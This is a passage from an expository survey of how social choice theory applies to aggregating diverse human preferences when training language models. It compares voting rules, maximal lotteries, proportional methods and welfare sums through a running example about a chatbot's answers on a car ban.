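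The study did not test the models against unanimity, and low toxicity does not show that a model respects every group. The study does suggest that how disagreement is handled matters more than it seems. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, but training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by only 0.035. Keeping every rating instead of the majority's lowered it by 0.084. Ali and colleagues also found considerable disagreement within each demographic group, so a single vote per group would have hidden much of it.

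### Giving each group its share of the responses

Xiao and colleagues propose a different standard, preference matching, for systems that choose their responses partly at random. If three of five people prefer x to y, they argue, a chatbot that always sends x ignores the other two, so it should send x 60% of the time and y 40%. Standard training achieves this if the Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled preferences exactly and the chatbot sends each response with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward.

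Pooled preferences often do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, as with Condorcet's cycle. For these cases Xiao and colleagues define group preference matching. This method divides the voters into subgroups whose preferences the model can represent, finds the matching probabilities for each subgroup, and averages them in proportion to the subgroups' sizes. Such a division always exists, because each voter can form a subgroup alone. If every voter does, each subgroup gives its voter's favourite a probability of essentially 1, so the average probability of a response is essentially the share of voters who rank it first.

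The result can depend on how voters are divided into subgroups, although Xiao and colleagues state that it does not. Suppose one voter ranks x, y, z and another ranks z, y, x. As separate subgroups, they give x and z a probability of one half each. As a single subgroup, they are evenly split on every pair, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses equal scores, and each gets a probability of one third. The definition therefore needs a fixed choice of subgroups, and single voters are the natural choice.

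Standard training fails this requirement because pooled comparisons do not record which option each voter ranks first. Six voters who each hold a different one of the six possible rankings of x, y and z are evenly split on every pair, as are the two voters with opposite rankings. Training therefore gives the same result for both populations, although y is the first choice of two voters in the larger one and of no one in the smaller. No method that uses only the pooled shares can distinguish them.

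In the car-ban example, the probabilities are as follows.

| Response | Standard training | Group preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| a (for the ban) | 37% | 67% |
| b (against the ban) | 18% | 33% |
| c (both sides) | 37% | 0% |
| d (refusal) | 8% | 0% |

Group preference matching is fair to G3 in the sense that G3 gets its favourite response a third of the time. With this method, the chatbot never sends d, which every group likes less than c. But it also never sends c, because no group ranks c first. Since c is the only response that every group accepts, at least one group rejects whatever the chatbot sends.

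To train a model towards these probabilities, Xiao and colleagues suggest weighting each comparison of x with y by P(x)/(P(x) + P(y)), where P(x) is the share of voters who rank x first. For c and d, the only pair whose order all three groups agree on, both shares are zero, so the weight is undefined.

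## How consensus methods compare with voting rules

A voting rule returns a result for every profile, even when no option is acceptable to all the groups. Many voting rules still choose the option nearest to a consensus. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) shows how to construct such a rule by defining what agreement would look like, measuring how much the voters' rankings would have to change to reach it, and choosing the option that needs the least change.

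### Counting the changes

The rule depends on how agreement is defined and how change is measured. Change is usually measured in swaps, each of which exchanges two neighbouring options in one voter's ranking. In the car-ban example, G1 ranks the responses a, c, b, d, G2 ranks them a, c, d, b, and G3 ranks them b, c, d, a. The last four columns of the table show how much change each response needs.

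| Rule | What counts as agreement | Measure of change | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Everyone ranks the option first | Rankings altered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Borda | Everyone ranks the option first | Swaps | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Kemeny | Everyone has the same ranking, with the option on top | Swaps | 5 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Dodgson | The option beats every other by majority | Swaps | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

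Response a tops two rankings and needs three swaps to top G3's. Response c is second in every ranking, so it needs one swap in each, also three in total. *Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules* (2016) gives an option's Borda score, with n voters and m options, as n(m − 1) minus the number of swaps it needs to top every ranking. Both a and c therefore have a Borda score of 9 − 3 = 6. The other three rules choose a.

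Approval voting also fits the recipe, as *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) notes. If agreement means that everyone accepts an option, and the measure is the number of missing acceptances, then c is missing none, a one, b two and d three. Approval voting therefore returns the intersection of the acceptable sets if it is not empty, and otherwise the options missing the fewest acceptances.

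Fitting the recipe is by itself weak evidence that a voting rule is good. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (2010) cites a proof that every voting rule fits it if one allows unnatural definitions of agreement or distance. Even natural definitions can produce a flawed rule when combined. Dodgson's rule combines a majority standard with a count of swaps in individual rankings, and *Distance rationalization of social rules* (2016) notes that the rule fails homogeneity, which means that replacing every voter with the same number of copies can change the winner.

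The Kemeny rule also has a justification that doesn't depend on compromise. Suppose there is one correct ranking, and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p above one half, independently of all other judgments. Each disagreement between a voter and a proposed ranking over a pair then multiplies the likelihood of that ranking by (1 − p)/p, so the ranking with the fewest disagreements is the most likely to be correct. This is a good reason to use the rule for questions of fact, but applying the same reasoning to the car ban would mean treating G3's values as four mistakes.

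### What the decision costs

The total number of swaps does not show how they are divided among the groups. Response a needs three swaps, all by G3, which would have to move its last choice to the top. Response c also needs three, but three different groups would make one each. A rule that minimised the largest number of swaps required of any group would choose c, with a maximum of one, against three for every other response.

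The Borda count is the most conciliatory of the four rules, which fits its good results in Chooi and colleagues' tests of minority vetoes. Halpern and colleagues say it favours broad acceptability over intense support. They also mention the classic complaint that it gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The other drawback is that every rule in the table violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate this with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red, so blue wins. Then green becomes an option. The first two people rank it between red and blue, and the other three rank it last. The Borda count gives red seven points, blue six and green two, so red wins. If the first two people ranked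 green last instead, blue would win by eight points to seven, even though nobody changed their mind about red and blue.

One could defend the Borda count here because the two people who rank even green above blue may dislike blue more than the others dislike red. But rankings don't show whether this is true, and somebody can decide the result by adding or removing green.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

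Groups can also decide without consensus by using a lottery. The margin of response x over response y is the share of voters who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q, a response drawn from p has an average margin of at least zero over a response drawn from q. Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984.

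Finding a maximal lottery means solving a zero-sum game in which two players each choose a response and score the margin by which it beats the other's. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a solution exists. Suppose x beats y by 10 percentage points, y beats z by 20, and z beats x by 30. In a three-way cycle like this, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so x gets 1/3, y gets 1/2 and z gets 1/6. No response then has a positive average margin over a response drawn from the lottery.

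Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training. It skips the reward model and trains a language model to give responses that do as well as possible against the strongest opponent, usually by making the model compete against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery, even if some people are indifferent between two responses, as long as they choose at random when asked to compare them. In practice, the usual penalty for moving far from the original model pulls the result away from the exact lottery.

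They tested this with Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours. Standard RLHF and a form of Nash learning both produced models that chose blue when only red and blue were available. When green was added, the RLHF model switched to red, while the Nash learning model stayed with blue. When the preferences formed a cycle, Nash learning produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF arbitrarily settled on green. The tests confirm the theory, but they used only one-word answers, so they provide little evidence about longer responses.

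Two other theoretical results support maximal lotteries. Felix Brandt and Florian Brandl showed in 2020 that maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. These versions do not require collective preferences to be transitive. Halpern and colleagues report that if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, no method that uses one comparison per person has a substantially better worst-case guarantee for average utility than maximal lotteries.

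The independence condition in the 2020 result applies to comparisons between whole lotteries, not to the probabilities of single options. In the cycle above, deleting z would raise the probability of x from 1/3 to 1 and lower that of y from 1/2 to 0.

The maximal lottery changes little for minorities, because its randomness resolves cycles but does not share out influence. If one response beats all the others by majority, it gets a probability of 1. The lottery therefore always sends response a in the car-ban example, and a group of 49% facing a united 51% gets nothing.

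### Probabilities in proportion to support

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an axiom meant to prevent this, called population-proportional alignment. If w(x) is the share of people who rank x first, the system must give each response x a probability of at least α × w(x), for some α above zero that may depend on the profile. The paper combines this axiom with a limit on manipulation and two older axioms, monotonicity and a form of unanimity. Under monotonicity, a response never becomes less likely because somebody ranks it higher. Under the paper's form of unanimity, if everyone prefers x to y, x must be at least as likely as y.

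Random dictatorship picks one voter at random and returns that voter's favourite. It satisfies all four axioms and achieves α = 1. It gives the same probabilities as Xiao and colleagues' preference matching with single voters, and shares the problem that pooled comparisons do not show people's first choices.

Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by using an upper bound on w(x). Everyone who ranks x first also prefers x to each rival, so w(x) cannot exceed x's worst result in a head-to-head comparison. They call this worst result u(x) and choose each response with probability proportional to u(x). In the car-ban example, u is 2/3 for a, 1/3 for b, 1/3 for c and 0 for d, which adds up to 4/3, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0.

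The value of α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the u's, which is 3/4 here, so a developer can calculate a guarantee from the comparisons alone. No method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 2/m for every profile with m options. If every pair of responses splits people evenly, the data don't favour any response, and sending each with probability 1/m gives the best guarantee. But half the people might rank one particular response first and the other half rank it last, in which case it should have had a probability of 1/2.

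Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. With two responses and a 51–49 split, a majority rule must send the first every time, while the axiom requires sending the second at least sometimes. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a compromise by making the probability of x proportional to

u(x) × e^(β × u(x)).

At β = 0 this is the original method. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the response with the largest u, which is the majority winner if there is one.

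| Method | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices (random dictatorship) | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues, β = 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues, β = 5 | 84% | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The axiom considers only first choices, so response c gets a quarter of the probability only because the comparisons can't rule out that somebody ranks it first. Although c is acceptable to everyone, at β = 0 the chatbot has a three-in-four chance of sending a response that some group rejects.

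Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, then tested it by training a language model with three billion parameters. The win rate in the table is the chance that people prefer the method's choice to a random film or, in the last three tests, to the untrained model's answer.

| Test | Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
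| Films | Proportional, β = 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 86% | 0.00 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional, β = 0 | 62% | 0.09 |
| Simple or expert answers | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
| Simple or expert answers | Proportional, β = 0 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | Proportional, β = 0 | 84% | 0.50 |

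The film results show a clear trade-off between pleasing most people and representing everyone. The results for full-length answers are much weaker. In those tests, 80% of the simulated users wanted one kind of answer and 20% wanted the other. With only two kinds of answer, the theory predicts α = 1, but the trained model reached only 0.14 for expertise, barely better than DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in GPT-4.1's classification of the answers, though part of it may also come from the training itself.

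### Dishonest rankings

All these methods depend on what people report. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* describes a debate in the Roman Senate about the freedmen of a consul who had died violently. The senators were divided about equally between acquittal, banishment and execution. Pliny, who presided and favoured acquittal, called for a plurality vote because acquittal had slightly more first-choice support. The senators who wanted execution then voted for banishment, their second choice, and it won.

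Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that such opportunities are unavoidable. Suppose a rule picks exactly one winner from every profile of rankings, and at least three options can win. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, there is a profile in which some voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking. (The voter may need to know how everyone else will vote, which is more realistic in a small committee than among thousands of annotators.)

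When colleagues raised this problem with the Borda count, Borda replied that he intended the method "for only honest men". In the car-ban example, G3 can break the tie between options a and c by pretending to like c best. G1 can respond by ranking c last, and option a then wins by six points to five.

The problem remains when a method chooses by lottery. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if a lottery method always chooses an option that everyone ranks first, and voters never gain by misreporting their preferences, the method must be a random dictatorship, possibly one that gives voters unequal chances. Since pooled comparisons can't be used to implement an equal random dictatorship, no training method that uses only such comparisons can have both properties when there are three or more options.

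### Dishonest acceptances

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover methods based on acceptance, because groups submit acceptances instead of rankings and the result may contain several options or none. If a threshold rule judges each option separately, a group can help an option only by accepting it and hurt it only by rejecting it, so a group that wants acceptable options to pass and unacceptable ones to fail has no reason to lie. This suits Dong and colleagues' purpose, a pre-selection that removes only indefensible options.

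The incentives change when the system has to send one response and uses a default if the groups accept none in common. In the car-ban example, the system sends c if every group answers honestly, which gives the groups utilities of 6, 6 and 5. Any group can make the intersection empty by pretending to reject c. The table shows what each group would then get.

| Default | G1 | G2 | G3 | Who gains by rejecting c |
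|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 10 | 0 | G1 and G2 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 10 | G3 |
| c | 6 | 6 | 5 | nobody |
| d | 0 | 2 | 2 | nobody |

A group therefore benefits from reporting a smaller acceptable set if it prefers the default to the shared option. A bad default can instead give a group a reason to report a larger set. If G3 honestly demands a utility of 6, the acceptable sets have no option in common, and G3 gets only 2 from the default d. It would do better to pretend that c is acceptable.

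Even a default that everyone dislikes does not guarantee honesty when every group prefers more than one option to it. In the bargaining game that Ali gave to language models, plans P1 and P4 were both better for everyone than the fallback. The proposer's group would get 51 from P1 and 57 from P4, while the requesting party would get 58 and 47. The proposer gains by rejecting P1 if the requesting party still accepts P4, and the requesting party gains by rejecting P4 if the proposer still accepts P1. If both reject the plan they like less, neither plan remains and they get the fallback payoffs of 41 and 42.

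### Limiting what a lie can gain

Kim and colleagues do not try to make lying pointless. Instead, they limit how likely a group can make its favourite response. Suppose a share w of the people rank x first. They do best, by this measure, if they continue to report x as their first choice and change only the rest of their ranking. Whatever they report, the u's of the other responses add up to at least 1 − w, because each u is at least as large as that response's share of first choices. The probability of x is therefore at most

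u(x)/(u(x) + 1 − w),

which is never more than (1 + w)/2.

The second bound is weak for small groups, since it would let 10% of the people raise their favourite to 55%. The first is usually much tighter. If the group's favourite has a u of 0.3, the limit is 25%.

RLHF and Nash learning have no such limit. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, 30% of people rank x, y, z, 45% rank y, x, z, and 25% rank z, x, y. The Borda count chooses x, but the 45% can make y win by ranking x last. With three groups of almost equal size, Nash learning can produce a lottery that always chooses the first group's favourite, but the third group can then create a false cycle that makes its own favourite almost certain to be chosen. In the film data, the average gain from manipulation was 6.1 percentage points for RLHF, 1.2 for Nash learning and 0.09 for the proportional method with β = 1.

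A group can misreport its ranking to make its favourite option more likely and still end up worse off. In the car-ban example with β = 0, G3 can report b, a, c, d instead of its true ranking, b, c, d, a. This lowers u(c) to zero and raises the probability of b from 25% to 33%, exactly the limit. But it also raises the probability of a from 50% to 67% and reduces that of c to zero, so G3's average utility falls from 3.75 to 3.33.

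### Clones and minority vetoes

People can also influence a result by adding options. *Split Cycle* (2020) defines a set of clones as two or more options that every voter ranks together, with no other option between them. A method is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes which options outside the set win, or whether some member of the set wins.

Independence of clones protects against changing the result by adding a copy of a candidate. A copy splits its own side's vote under plurality but can help that side under the Borda count. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example in which 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a. If someone adds a copy of b that everyone ranks just below the original, b wins the Borda count by 138 points to 124, even though most voters prefer a.

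RLHF inherits this weakness, and near-copies are harder to remove than exact ones. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives a response less weight in training if many others resemble it. A developer then has to define resemblance, which is no easier than deciding how to measure a set of policies or statements for the veto core. Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies, but a near-copy can change them no matter how close it is to the original. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) studies a weaker standard, which rules out cases where each of two near-copies would win without the other but both lose when both are present. Under this standard, a near-copy can still hurt an option's chances in some other ways.

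Minority vetoes can also be vulnerable to copied options. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) shows that the simple veto rule, which chooses the option that the fewest voters rank last, is extremely easy to manipulate this way. In the car-ban example, c wins because no group ranks it last. If someone adds a copy of option a, G3 can rank only one of the two last, so the other ties with c.

No method that always returns at least one option can satisfy both clone-proofness and Moulin's proportional veto. Suppose 60 voters prefer a to b and 40 prefer b to a. Add nine copies of b, which makes eleven options. By the formula that Ianovski and Kondratev use, the 40 voters may veto four options, and they prefer the other ten to a, so they block a. A clone-proof method must then reject a in the original choice between a and b. If we instead add nine copies of a, the 60 voters may veto six options and they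 block b, so a clone-proof method must also reject b in the original choice, which leaves it no option to return.

The conflict arises because a proportional veto depends on counting options, while the result of a clone-proof method must not depend on how many copies of an option there are. The intersection of acceptable sets gives every group a veto without counting options, so adding a copy does not affect whether other options pass. The method is clone-proof as long as each group accepts or rejects all copies of an option together. It avoids the conflict because it can return nothing, as it would here if each voter accepted only their favourite.

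## How consensus methods compare with sums and minimums of welfare

Voting rules mostly use the groups' rankings. A developer who also knows how strongly each group feels can add up utilities instead. In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for doing so. His argument relies on unanimity, as consensus methods do, but it produces a complete ranking.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries over options, and it has three assumptions:

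- Each group ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function W.
- If every group is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Then W must be a weighted sum of the groups' utilities plus a constant:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + k.

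Pareto indifference means that W depends only on the groups' expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages every group's utility, and by the second assumption it also averages W. W must therefore be a weighted sum of the groups' utilities plus a constant. Harsanyi's proof contains a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors found other proofs.

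Pareto indifference does not restrict the weights. It never applies in the car-ban example, because no two different lotteries over the four responses give all three groups the same utilities. Weights of 1, 1 and −4 would therefore satisfy the assumptions, even though they rank d above c when every group prefers c. Unanimity rules out this ranking. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) show in a very general setting that stronger Pareto conditions correspond to positive weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) assumes that every combination of utilities occurs in some social state, to ensure that enough conflicts of this kind can arise.

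*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) mentions a long debate about what the theorem means for ethics. Sen and Weymark objected that the theorem's utilities only describe choices between lotteries. G1's utility of 6 for c means that G1 is indifferent between c and a lottery with a 60% chance of its favourite response and a 40% chance of its least favourite. G2's utility for c is also 6, but it doesn't follow that c benefits both groups equally.

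Peter Diamond objected to the assumption about society in 1967 because it implies that if a and b are equally good for society, a coin toss between them is exactly as good as either. But many people would consider the toss fairer.

The same assumption also requires completeness, the only part of it that the strong Pareto rule fails when applied to lotteries. McCarthy and colleagues' theorem covers incomplete rankings by letting W be a list of numbers instead of one number. For the strong Pareto rule, the list contains each group's utility, and one lottery ranks at least as high as another if none of its entries is lower.

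### From every weighting to one

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each group gets in the sum. Suppose no one is allowed to choose the weights, so we accept a comparison between two options only if every non-negative weighting supports it. The result is the strong Pareto rule.

Option x is at least as good as option y for every group exactly when x has at least as high a weighted sum of welfare under every choice of non-negative weights. If x is at least as good for every group, no such weights can give y the higher sum. Conversely, if x's sum is at least as high under all such weights, this includes the cases where a single group has all the weight, so x is at least as good as y for each group.

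If the weights in the car-ban example add up to 1, response a scores 10(1 − w₃) and c scores 6 − w₃, so a is ahead of c as long as G3's weight is below 4/9. With equal weights, a wins easily. If G1 and G2 have equal weights, c, the one response that everyone accepts, has the highest sum only when G3's weight is in the narrow range between 4/9 and 1/2. Above that range, b wins.

Sen's partial comparability is a middle ground between fixing the weights and leaving them completely open. He illustrated it in 1970 with Nero playing the fiddle while Rome burned. Nobody knows exactly how to weigh Nero's pleasure against the other Romans' suffering, but all plausible weights lead to the same verdict.

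In the example, people might agree on a maximum ratio between the weights given to any two groups' utilities. The table shows how high this maximum can be before a comparison becomes disputed.

| Comparison | Largest ratio of weights at which it holds |
|---|---|
| a above c | 1.6 |
| a above b | 1.8 |
| c above b | 2 |
| b above d | 5 |
| a above d | 9 |
| c above d | no limit |

At a ratio of 1, all groups count equally and the ranking is complete. At a ratio of 3, only d's position at the bottom is certain. The rankings are transitive at every ratio because each consists of the comparisons shared by a set of transitive rankings.

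This seems a promising compromise for a developer who doesn't want to leave five of the six pairs unranked. However, each additional pair is ranked over some group's objection. G3 can block the ranking of a above c only if its utility may count for more than 1.6 times as much as the others', so agreeing on a limit below 1.6 means asking G3 to give up a veto.

### Sums, minimums and products

The sum, the minimum and the product of utilities all satisfy unanimity when every group strictly prefers the same option (for the product, utilities must also be nonnegative). They differ when only some groups gain. If a rewrite of response a raised G1's utility from 10 to 11 and changed nothing for the others, the sum would rise, but the minimum and the product would stay at 0. A common fix for the minimum is to break ties by comparing the second-worst-off group, then the third, and so on.

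Lotteries cause a deeper problem. A coin toss between a and b gives the groups expected utilities of 6, 5 and 5. Suppose the alternative is a bland response that each group values at 1. A developer who calculates the minimum for each outcome and then averages will score the toss 0 and choose the bland response, which every group likes less. Taking the minimum of the expected utilities avoids this, but then the toss scores 5 although a and b each score 0, which violates Harsanyi's assumption about society. The product has the same problem. By Harsanyi's theorem, only weighted sums can in general satisfy this assumption and avoid choosing an option that every group likes less.

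With fixed utility scales, all three measures compare two options using only the utilities of those two. They still violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as Arrow stated it, because his condition lets the comparison depend only on how the groups rank the two options. If G3's utility for c rose from 5 to 9, G3's ranking would stay the same, but the sum for c would rise from 17 to 21 and exceed the sum for a.

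Rescaling each group's utilities to run from 0 to 10 also violates the version of independence that allows utilities to matter. The utilities in the example already have this range. If the developer removes b and rescales the remaining utilities, G3's utility for c becomes 10 and G2's becomes 5. The sum for c is then 21 and the sum for a is 20, so removing b reverses the order of a and c.

The measures also need different kinds of comparison between groups. The table shows which response wins when all of G3's numbers change but its preferences over lotteries stay the same.

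| Change to G3's utilities | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a | c | c |
| Doubled | b and c tie | c | c |
| 3 added to each | a | c | a |
| 7 added to each | a | a | a |

Sums of welfare require a common unit across groups, but the zero point of each scale doesn't matter. Products require a meaningful zero for each group, but not a common unit. Minimums require comparable welfare levels because they depend on which group is worst off. Changing the unit or zero point of any group's scale doesn't affect the strong Pareto rule, which is its main advantage over all three measures.

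*TriAlign* (2026) trains a language model using the product of social groups' rewards, with a small constant added to each group's reward to keep the calculation stable. It can use a product because the researchers define the rewards themselves. Most developers have only comparisons, which do not determine the zero point that a product requires.

### Learning the average from comparisons

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) rely on this missing zero in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They assume several types of user, each with its own reward function, and ask which ways of combining the rewards rank responses the same way under every set of reward functions consistent with the users' choices. Under weak conditions, only an affine combination (a weighted sum plus a constant) does this. Adding a constant to one type's rewards doesn't change that type's choices,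 but it can change the minimum or the product, as the last two rows of the table show.

The proof does not require equal weights. Shirali and colleagues favour the plain average because unequal weights need strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. The units of reward also depend on the assumed Bradley–Terry model, in which a reward difference of 1 means a person picks the better response 73% of the time. Someone who answers erratically because a question is confusing therefore appears to care less about it.

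Even the average cannot be estimated if the data do not record who made each comparison. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which 70% slightly prefer a new option to the status quo and the rest strongly oppose it. If the status quo has utility 0 for everyone and the new option has utility 1 for the first group and −10 for the second, the new option's average utility is −2.3. Yet about 51% of answers favour the new option, so standard training gives it the higher score.

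Aouad and colleagues' remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss function. Standard training depends on how confidently the model predicts each answer, while the sign estimator only counts how many answers the model predicts correctly. They prove that its ranking matches average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that condition, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so majority voting and adding up utilities give the same ranking.

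The condition is hard to meet when groups conflict, because it rules out a small group with intense preferences unless that group has a counterpart on the other side. In the 70–30 example, the sign estimator makes the same mistake as standard training. But it can still help when the condition fails. In a simulation without symmetry, using models of real users, it disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, versus 12% for standard training.

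Another option is to have each person judge the same pair several times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility to detect. Halving Δ therefore adds a roughly constant number of repeats. The proof assumes that repeated answers are independent, but people may remember their earlier answers. Repeats are also scarce in existing data. One large collection from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user.

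### Reading the sum off unanimous answers

Shirali and colleagues also consider a dataset in which every type of user judges every pair. Surprisingly, a developer can find the average by training only on comparisons where all types gave the same answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one type picks x over y are e raised to that type's reward difference. Multiplying the odds across types adds the differences in the exponent, so

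(chance that all pick x) / (chance that all pick y) = e^(sum of the reward differences).

If the utilities in the car-ban example are Bradley–Terry rewards, the differences between a and c are 4, 4 and −5, which sum to 3. The three groups would unanimously pick a about 20 times as often as c. But they would agree in only 0.7% of comparisons, and in almost all of those G3 would have picked a by mistake. Unanimous answers in noisy data are therefore poor evidence that groups share a preference.

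Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any loss that trains the language model directly on comparisons judged by every type and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B only on unanimous comparisons, using simulated preferences about length, agreement with the true average rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they redrew the simulated answers for each pair until all types agreed, so the test didn't measure how much discarding data would hurt performance. They suggest that learning a separate reward for each type and averaging the rewards may be more practical.

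Shirali and colleagues criticize standard training for promoting mediocrity, but the same behavior would be a merit if the goal were to maximize minimum welfare. Suppose one type of user values a long summary at 4, a second values a short one at 4, and a third values neither. All three value a medium-length summary at 1. Under standard training, the medium summary ranks first, even though its total value is 3 and the other two each total 4. But the medium summary has the highest minimum, because it is the only one that gives every type something.

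### What pairwise answers hide about fairness

To reduce inequality, a developer needs to know the spread of utilities as well as their average. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies voters whose utilities are weighted sums of a response's features. One comparison per voter is enough to find the average of these utilities, but finding their spread takes two comparisons per voter, or one in which the voter also says whether the preference is strong.

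They can recover the average, which Shirali and colleagues cannot, because they assume that every voter's weights have the same overall size, which gives the voters a common unit. Their model also fixes a zero, so they can approximate Nash welfare too.

One proposed objective is the average utility minus α times the standard deviation. In the car-ban example, c scores higher than a when α exceeds about 0.24, so even a mild dislike of inequality is enough to favor c. But this objective can violate unanimity. If x gives three groups 1 each and y gives them 2, 2 and 11, everyone prefers y, yet at α = 1, y scores about 0.76 and x scores 1.

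Collecting more pairwise comparisons does not always help. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that a person's egalitarian values may not affect their pairwise answers at all. The paper studies one person's opinion about a whole decision rule, such as how to share out goods over time. Suppose there are two goods to share between Ann and Ben, and an egalitarian wants each to get one. If asked who should get the first good, the egalitarian can't say, because that depends on who gets the second. Any other value the person holds, however weak, then decides the answer.

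Suppose the person gives a weight of 90% to egalitarianism and 10% to favouring family, and Ann is family. The person will always answer "Ann", so a system that learns from these answers will give Ann both goods. By the person's own values, that allocation scores 0.10, while giving each recipient one good scores 0.95.

Flanigan and Si's example has a troubling consequence for consensus methods, although they do not study disagreement between people. If the example included a second egalitarian, one related to Ben, the two egalitarians would agree that sharing is far better than giving everything to one recipient, but they would give opposite answers to every question. Applying the strong Pareto rule to their answers would reveal no agreement. Developers would have to ask about whole rules, or the principles behind them, to discover what the two have in common.

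### Guaranteeing each group a minimum

When everyone receives the same response, a developer can protect the worst-off group by adjusting the weights. In the car-ban example, weights of 1, 1 and 1.8 make c win, with a minimum utility of 5. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proves a similar result about a budget for human labels, where utility means how accurately the labels reflect a person's preferences. If some allocation of the budget meets every group's minimum, then there are weights under which at least one of the best allocations does too, but it is difficult to know which weights to use.

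The minimum welfare from a shared response can't be very high when groups want opposite things. In the example, the best lottery over responses picks c with probability 10/11 and b with probability 1/11. It guarantees each group about 55% of the utility of its favourite response.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) obtain stronger guarantees in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* by letting the response depend on the user's groups. Training a separate model for each group is easy if the groups don't overlap. If they do, a user in several groups can still receive only one response at a time, and K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations of membership. Their method, GLHF, learns a single policy from one comparison per user. In each round, it combines the lotteries it maintains for that user's groups, then updates them based on the user's answer. The amount of data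 it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group gets smaller.

With enough data, each group receives at least this share of the average utility it could get from its own best fixed lottery:

2(e^β − 1) / (β(e^β + 1)).

Here utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently people choose the response they value more. The guaranteed share falls from 92% at β = 1 to 20% at β = 10, because someone who always picks the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is. These are worst-case figures, and the share approaches 100% for a group whose members nearly all have the same favourite. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed choice for the worst-served group was on average 1.08 times as good as what it got under GLHF and 1.28 times as good as what it got under Nash learning.

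For the car-ban question, such a system would argue for the ban to G1 and G2 and against it to G3. Every group would get its favourite response, but no one would get c, the response that presents both sides. Halpern and colleagues warn that this kind of personalisation may reinforce people's existing views. Personalisation is also impossible when the groups must share one outcome, as they would if the AI system were advising the city on whether to impose the ban.

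### Unanimity against private choices

Unanimity is the only requirement so far that sums, minimums and consensus methods share. Sen's liberal paradox (1970) gives a reason to doubt even unanimity. In his example, a prude and a lewd person have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have the lewd person read it. The lewd person most wants the prude to read it, and least wants it to go unread.

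Suppose each person may decide whether to read the book. Given the lewd person's choice, the social ranking must put "the lewd person reads it" above "nobody reads it". Given the prude's choice, it must put "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it". But both prefer the prude reading it to the lewd person reading it, so unanimity puts "the prude reads it" above "the lewd person reads it", which completes a cycle.

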